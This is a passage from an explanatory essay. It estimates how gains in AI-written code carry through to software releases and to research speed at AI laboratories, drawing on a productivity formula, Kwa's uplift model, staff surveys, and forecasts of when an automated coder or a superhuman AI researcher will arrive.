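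The gains from sync agents are far above the ceiling, so the agents must do more than write code. The evidence is strongest for the middle stages, commits and PRs. After subtracting the whole gain among Docker adopters, sync agents still show gains of 86% in commits and 43% in PRs, against ceilings of 32% and 20%. The remaining gain in releases is only 8%, which autocomplete could have produced under the formula.

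Agents don't seem to help with releasing itself. Applying the formula twice to their 65% gain in PRs gives a 21% gain in releases, close to the measured 20%. This fits the researchers' description of sync agents, which help people only up to the PR stage. The match is weaker for projects, where the same calculation gives a 34% gain and the measured gain is 26%.

The formula also implies that a modest gain at a late stage can increase releases more than a much larger gain at an early stage. Doubling the number of lines raises releases by 8%, while doubling the number of PRs raises them by 25%.

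### Problems with the formula

Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized and their parameter estimates suggestive. A formula with two parameters fitted to five data points will usually come fairly close, but this one misses the PR figure by 8 points, about three standard errors. Measured commits also rose by more than the formula allows even with unlimited code, though that could be chance.

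**The ceiling depends on the line count.** Most of autocomplete's gain disappears in the first step, from 228% more lines to 51% more files. This drop is the main reason the estimate of σ is so low, but lines are the least reliable measure in the study because AI code tends to be wordy.

Comparing the published formula with a simpler rule shows how much this matters. The comparison leaves out lines and starts from the 51% gain in files. Under the simpler rule, which corresponds to a σ of 1 and has no ceiling, each stage keeps 68% of the logarithm of the gain.

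| Stage | Measured | Formula (θ = 0.75, σ = 0.25) | Constant 68% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% | 29% | 32% |
| PRs opened | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

The formula and the constant rule fit the data about equally well and give fairly similar forecasts for moderate gains. If commits double, releases rise by 17% under the formula and 24% under the constant rule. But if commits rise tenfold, the forecasts are 20% and 106%. The data aren't enough to tell which is right for large gains, because they come from a tool that raised commits by about a third.

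The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ. With θ at 0.75, unlimited code raises releases by 9% if σ is 0.25, 31% if σ is 0.5, and 125% if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 would give 12%, but the agreement between 0.25 and 0.3 is weak support, because 0.3 applies to tasks across a whole economy and 0.25 to neighboring stages of software production.

**A tool without AI gives a similar pattern.** Docker adopters changed 183% more lines. From that figure, the formula gives gains of 52%, 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the next five stages. The measured gains were 68%, 23%, 22%, 4% and 12%, a looser fit than for autocomplete. Docker doesn't write code, so if a burst of ordinary work produces much the same pattern, some of the shrinkage probably comes from how the study counts each stage. For instance, a few huge changes can multiply a developer's line count without adding a release.

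**Human effort doesn't stay fixed.** A team with more code to review can hire reviewers or have programmers spend more time reviewing. If effort at the next stage grows by a factor B, the last term in the formula becomes (1 − θ)B^ρ. When output at the earlier stage doubles, output at the next stage rises by 43% if effort there stays the same, by 81% if effort rises by 50%, and by 100% if effort doubles.

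Data from the company that set out to double its PRs allow a rough check of the formula. Its PRs grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, its reviewers to 1.5 times and its human-reviewed PRs to about 2.4 times (3.1 × 68% ÷ 89%). The formula gives 2.2 times with the extra reviewers and 1.5 times without them. The match between 2.2 and 2.4 is partly luck, since reviews had also become lighter and the parameters come from other stages. But the comparison suggests that a forecast can be much too low if it ignores new reviewers.

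The researchers assume θ and σ are the same at every stage, though approving a change and packaging a release are very different jobs. They also treat the model's final output as the quality of the released software, but their count of releases doesn't measure quality.

### Whether the discount shrinks over time

Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 20% with sync agents, so newer tools seem to deliver more finished software. But the share of the gain in commits that carried through to releases was no higher for sync agents (about 25%) than for autocomplete (about 32%). The autocomplete figure has a standard error of roughly 12 points, so the apparent fall could easily be chance.

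The formula implies that the share falls as the gain grows, so tools may have improved at later stages even if their share is flat or falling. At the measured gains in commits, the formula gives shares of 32% for autocomplete and 21% for sync agents. The sync agents' measured share is slightly higher, at 25%, as one would expect if they also help people open PRs. To tell whether the discount is shrinking, forecasters should therefore compare tools with similar gains.

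Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between coding gains and releases may narrow as tools take over later stages. Some projects already let software approve or merge PRs, but nobody has yet measured how this affects releases.

Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. The programmer Armin Ronacher compares software to the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn scarce and faster spinning then made fiber scarce. Each invention raised total output by less than it sped up its own step, until someone sped up the step that had become the new bottleneck.

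The full benefit of a new technology can also take years to arrive. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, after firms had spent years installing computers and reorganizing work around them.

In a 2021 article, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern as a productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology first has to retrain people and redesign its processes. Little of this work counts as output in official statistics, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. In a talk reposted by survival8 (2026), Jones gives the example of factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors. With steam, one central shaft drove the machines throughout the building. Electric motors could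 go anywhere, but factories took decades to rearrange their floors to use them well.

Something similar could be happening in software. A team might use its first months with agents to write better automated tests, so that people can review less later. Its releases would then rise long after its commits. In the GitHub data, the sync agents' effect on releases builds up gradually over the 30 weeks, while their effect on commits is large from the start. A longer study might find more than 20%.

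The forecast depends on whether the gain is delayed or held back by a bottleneck. If it is only delayed, releases should keep rising even when the tools and the number of commits stay the same. If people at a later stage are the limit, releases should stay flat until a tool takes over that stage or the team assigns more people to it. Researchers could find out which is happening by following early adopters for two or three years, but because the tools keep changing, some teams would need to stay on an old version.

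If tools take over one stage after another, the gain grows unevenly, with a jump at the end. The table uses the ten-hour feature again, assuming that AI needs no time for the stages it takes over and that people can spend the saved hours on any remaining work.

| Stages that AI does alone | Human hours left per feature | Features built, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Writing code | 6 | 1.7 |
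| Writing and review | 3 | 3.3 |
| Writing, review, testing and packaging | 1 | 10 |
| Everything, including deciding what to build | 0 | No limit from human time |

Automating the first four hours raises output by 67%, while automating the two hours of testing and packaging triples it, because only three hours of human work were left by then. Extrapolating from the first two steps would badly underestimate the effect of the third.

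Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in a model of the whole economy. They estimate that 87% of US business productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks, even with machines and people still improving at the tasks they already did. In their simulations of the future, growth speeds up slowly for decades and explodes only when AI takes over the last weak links, which happens around 2060 in the faster of their two scenarios.

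These dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti mark their numbers as preliminary, and they measured how many tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's argument but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Its forecast is higher mainly because automation could come sooner than they assume. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The main disagreement is about how soon AI will take over the remaining human tasks.

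For software, this means a forecaster should keep the discount unchanged until there is evidence that a stage no longer needs people, and then recalculate without that stage, rather than reduce the discount by a few points each year.

### A low, middle and high estimate

The following procedure uses the gain at one stage to estimate a range for the gain at a later stage. It assumes the forecaster has already checked that AI caused the initial gain.

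1. Start from the latest stage with a reliable measurement, and write the gain there as a multiplier, A.
2. Count the steps, n, from there to the stage of interest. From commits to releases there are three: PRs, projects and releases. From PRs opened to releases there are two. Leave out any step that software now does without people.
3. For the middle estimate, use the formula with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. There is a shortcut: calculate 1 − 1 ÷ A³, multiply it by 0.75 once for each step, and subtract the result from 1. The later multiplier is 1 divided by the cube root of what is left.
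4. For the low estimate, halve the middle gain. Subtracting Docker's gains leaves sync agents with 8% more releases, half of the 16% that the formula gives for their remaining gain in commits.
5. For the high estimate, assume that each step keeps 68% of the logarithm of the gain and that there is no ceiling. The later multiplier is A raised to the power 0.68^n.

For example, if a team's commits double, the calculation starts with 1 − 1 ÷ 8, which is 0.875. Multiplying that by 0.75 three times gives 0.369, and subtracting the result from 1 leaves 0.631. The cube root of 0.631 is 0.858, and 1 ÷ 0.858 is 1.17, so the middle estimate is 17% more releases. The table gives the range for gains of different sizes.

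| Commits, compared with before | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | +6% | +12% | +14% |
| 2 times | +8% | +17% | +24% |
| 3 times | +9% | +19% | +41% |
| 10 times | +10% | +20% | +106% |

The choice between the middle and high estimates matters little for gains of up to about two times, but for a tenfold gain it matters more than anything else in the calculation, and a single number would be misleading. The middle estimate is a reasonable default where people can still review and release only about as much work as before. The high estimate suits a team that has added reviewers or whose tools also help after the code is written.

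The true value could be below the low estimate. Codex users nearly doubled their own commits without any measurable gain in releases, so a team that knows nothing about its later stages should treat zero as possible.

Measuring a later stage narrows the range of estimates. Suppose the team that doubled its commits finds that it also opens 40% more PRs. With two steps left instead of three, the low, middle and high estimates are 8%, 16% and 17%. The middle estimate has hardly changed, but the high one has fallen from 24% because the PR figure has replaced a guess about one of the steps.

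The result already includes the losses between the two stages, such as rejected PRs and time in the review queue, because the parameters come from gains that developers achieved at each stage. Applying a separate discount for rejected work would count the same loss twice. The result doesn't include losses from repairs and unused features, because a release counts fully even if it only fixes last month's faults or nobody installs it.

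## Estimating AI research speed from a laboratory's code output

Many forecasts of when AI will automate its own development start from an estimate of how much it already speeds up the people who build it. If the estimate is too high, the forecast date comes out too early. Companies' safety rules depend on similar estimates. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for when AI doubles the company's overall pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July 2026 models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

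Outsiders can't observe how fast a laboratory's research is going, so they often start from its code.

### What Anthropic counted

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged lines. Merged lines are accepted output, so a forecast based on them doesn't need a further discount for rejected work. However, lines are the unit of output that AI inflates most easily, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

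The word "typical" is also misleading. The figure is total code divided by the number of people who wrote code for the company in the previous twelve months, so a few very heavy users of agents could account for much of the rise. The count covers the whole company, so it includes product code as well as research code.

### From code output to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in a July 2026 note what the eightfold rise implies for research. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them. The stage-by-stage formula used above for software releases holds human effort after the coding stage fixed, which limits the gain. Kwa instead assumes that researchers can move their hours between coding and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results.

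His model has five quantities:

- **M** is the multiplier on code output, here 8.
- **β** (beta) is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.
- **g** is how many times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding with AI.
- **σ** (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between code and the rest of research.
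- **U** is researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

Two equations connect them:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

The second equation follows from how researchers divide their time. The factor by which code output changes, M, equals the gain in coding speed, g, times the change in hours spent coding. If researchers split their time to get the most research done, their coding hours change by a factor of (g ÷ U)^(σ−1), so M = g × (g ÷ U)^(σ−1).

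The simplest case is σ = 1. The factor (g ÷ U)^0 is then 1, so researchers spend as many hours coding as before, and M equals g. Research output in this case is code^β × other work^(1−β). Other work hasn't changed and code has grown by a factor of M, so:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

An eightfold rise in code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive, even if the new code is as good as the old.

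When σ isn't 1, researchers change how they spend their time. The table shows a ten-hour day in which coding took five hours before AI.

| σ | Coding speedup (g) | Hours now spent coding | Code output | Other work | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 1.7 | 8 times | 1.66 times | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 8 times | Unchanged | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 8 times | 0.34 times | 2.91 |

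In the bottom row, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend more of their time coding when coding gets faster. They produce less than five times as much code per hour, but they code for most of the day, so their total code output is eight times as high. In the top row, code can't replace much else, so researchers finish their coding quickly and spend the saved hours on planning and analysis. In both cases code output grows far more than research does, because people use more code when it takes less time to produce.

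### Why the answer hardly depends on σ

The uplift in the table stays between 2.75 and 2.91 because two effects nearly cancel. A lower σ makes extra code worth less, but it also implies that researchers produced eight times as much code in less time, so their coding speedup must have been larger and freed more hours.

For values of σ near 1, Kwa shows that the effect of σ on ln U is proportional to (ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M. This is zero when M is about 7.4 (ln M = 2), which happens to be very close to Anthropic's figure of 8.

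The cancellation won't last if code output keeps growing. With M at 20, the same equations give an uplift of 3.4 if σ is 0.5 and 6.0 if σ is 2, so a forecaster who repeats the calculation with next year's figure will need to know σ.

The estimate depends heavily on β. An eightfold rise in code implies an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and kept it at 0.5 for simplicity.

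The result also depends on researchers dividing their time well. If σ is 0.5 but researchers still code for half the day because they enjoy it or because their managers like to see code, eight times as much code would bring an uplift of only 1.8. With a σ of 0.3, the uplift would be 1.3. If σ were 0.3 and researchers did divide their time well, producing eight times as much code would require a coding speedup of about 114 times, and they would spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ must be at least 0.5. Someone confident that σ is low could instead conclude that researchers are writing more code than their research needs. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

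### How much of the new code is equivalent to the old

Kwa considers several ways in which the eightfold figure could overstate useful code.

In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI allowed and others without it. Their changes were an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing an eightfold increase in code by 1.83 to adjust for the extra length leaves about 4.4 times as much equivalent code, which would put the uplift near 2.

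Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than a factor of about two of the growth in lines per person. That figure had reached 2.5 times the old level by late 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, and he doesn't think the newer models are much wordier. Even if the rise to 2.5 were all padding, the remaining growth would be a factor of 3.2, which gives an uplift of 1.8. But researchers who produce this much code may no longer read it all, so it could get longer without anyone objecting.

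AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than the code that runs a large experiment. Kwa modeled this by assuming that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code, so a 22.6-fold speedup for low-stakes code would mean a 2.8-fold speedup for high-stakes code. With this adjustment, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

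With AI, people also write barely useful code that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. In the model, each extra piece of code is already worth less than the last, so an additional discount is justified only if people write more of this code than makes sense for their research.

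Kwa's final central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one number. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. With β at 0.5, that implies an uplift of 1.6.

On a logarithmic scale, an uplift of 2.5 from eight times the code means that 44% of the gain survives, and an uplift of 1.6 means that about 22% does. Neither uplift includes any benefit from AI outside coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

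### Other estimates of uplift

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude much of the work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) said the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

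Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave much lower figures in *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos. He estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and later about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he has also privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole.

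The research group Epoch AI analyzed merged pull requests by 41 core contributors to the public code base of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each change without AI, and Epoch took the median of the three estimates. It then added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each day.

| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
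|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Days with more work than an unaided person could do around the clock became about 12 times as common between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Output need not have risen 12 times, because a modest rise in a typical day's work pushes many more days over a high threshold. If the hours follow a log-normal distribution, which Epoch doesn't assume, the shares of such days imply that the median day's work rose roughly 50%, from about 4.3 hours' worth to 6.3. The engineers were already using AI in 2025, so this is only the growth since then.

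Epoch treats its estimated hours as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different. The AI judges' estimates also varied, and on the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known forecaster, estimated that AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies by a factor of 2. He treated 1.04, from METR's second developer trial, as roughly a lower bound, and gave some weight to the Anthropic survey and to Greenblatt's figure of 1.7.

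The estimate of 2 is hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in code. If AI only doubles coding speed, people who used to code for half the day can at most quadruple their output by coding all day. So either AI had sped up coding at Anthropic at least fourfold, or at least half of the lines behind the eightfold figure were padding or the result of longer hours. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6, that share would be even larger. Differences between engineers and other staff may explain part of the conflict, but not all of it.

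### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project uses uplift to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its simple model assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives.

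The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from the post's publication in mid-August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. For any other starting uplift u:

months = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1))

Changing only the starting value moves the date as follows.

| Starting uplift | Where the value comes from | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Greenblatt's early-2026 estimate | 25 | September 2028 |
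| 2 | Kokotajlo | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | 13 | September 2027 |
| 8 | Merged lines with no discount | 7 | March 2027 |

Lowering the starting uplift from 2 to 1.6 delays the forecast by less than four months, while raising it to 4 brings the forecast forward by eight. Using the raw code figure brings it forward by 14 months. The effect is limited because halving the uplift delays the forecast by exactly one doubling time. Even a starting uplift of 1.25, the top of the range estimated above for experienced developers' merged PRs, gives a date in March 2029.

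The doubling time matters about as much as the starting value. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the automated coder arrives in November 2027, six months earlier than in Kokotajlo's median case. Kokotajlo based his 5-month doubling time partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures mean the gain doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because two colleagues he respects thought progress was slower.

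A constant exaggeration in the surveys would barely affect the doubling time. If the real gains were half the reported ones on a log scale, the uplift would have risen from 1.12 to 2, and the doubling time would increase from 2 months to 2.3. The surveys would give a misleading growth rate only if people had exaggerated more in the later one. That is possible, because the earlier survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one covered a broader group.

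The simple model leaves out the feedback in which better AI speeds up AI development. The group's full model includes it and estimates an uplift of 32 instead of 20 when an automated coder arrives. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

### What the November update changed

In August, the AI Futures Project found that extrapolating uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete gave similar dates for an automated coder. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier. The new post focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029, but all the forecasters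 now think it will probably happen in 2027.

The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which started from how fast Anthropic's models were improving instead of how much code or work its staff produced. METR estimated that this speed had roughly doubled and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%.

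This measurement is taken much closer to the end of the chain, so it avoids most of the problems with lines of code, but it has its own weaknesses. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check the parts that Anthropic redacted.

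The new post includes several simple forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the trend in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Using staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, the latest of these dates, though the forecasters warn that staff may exaggerate. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7 times, gives February 2027, or a later date if the speedup must also have been only 1.2 times in May.

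### Converting progress back into uplift

A 1.7-fold acceleration in progress is a much larger effect than a 1.7-fold uplift for researchers, because labor is only one input to progress. Greenblatt models the speed of software progress as labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. If compute doesn't change, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.65 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5.

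Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ran a similar calculation in reverse. Better software and bigger training runs both improve models, so AI must more than double the pace of software progress to double the overall pace through software alone. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times for the software speedup and, treating labor and experiment compute as equally important, squares it to get an uplift of 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about 12.

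Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more computing power. He estimates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. It also lowers the uplift needed to explain the acceleration. Since the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 sum to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the speed of software progress. If experiment compute grew beyond its old trend by the same factor as labor, a two- to threefold software speedup would need an uplift of only 2 to 3, close to Kwa's estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiment compute is separate.

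The gap between uplifts of 2.5 and 10 therefore depends largely on how much more computing power Anthropic's researchers have received. The estimates also differ in date, since Kwa used spring data and Cotra was estimating uplift in the fall, after several months of rapid progress.

### The case against heavy discounting

The discounts that apply to ordinary software may be too large for a laboratory. Low acceptance rates partly reflect missing feedback. In METR's maintainer study, for example, agents had only one attempt. At a laboratory, an engineer can tell the agent what is wrong and let it try again. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks without needing correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

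Other losses come from slow organizations. Many pull requests from AI agents in public projects went unmerged because nobody looked at them, which is weak evidence about what a company can do when its own staff are waiting for the code. Much research code also never needs a release or an audience, because it only has to give the researcher a result. So the losses that affect apps between merging and use apply mostly to the part of Anthropic's code that goes into products.

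A laboratory can also rebuild its review process around AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai website. People had missed all of those bugs, so this is an improvement, but about two-thirds would still have got through. Even so, Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck and that its staff have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

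The strongest argument comes from the measured acceleration. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, so a shortage of experiment compute can't be limiting AI to small gains. He adds that compute could still become the limit later. His argument assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it is weaker if Tadepalli is right.

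AI has probably changed judgment about what to do next less than any other part of research. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and had its models suggest an alternative. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that has already automated most of its coding can gain little more from faster coding if people still choose the experiments at their old speed.
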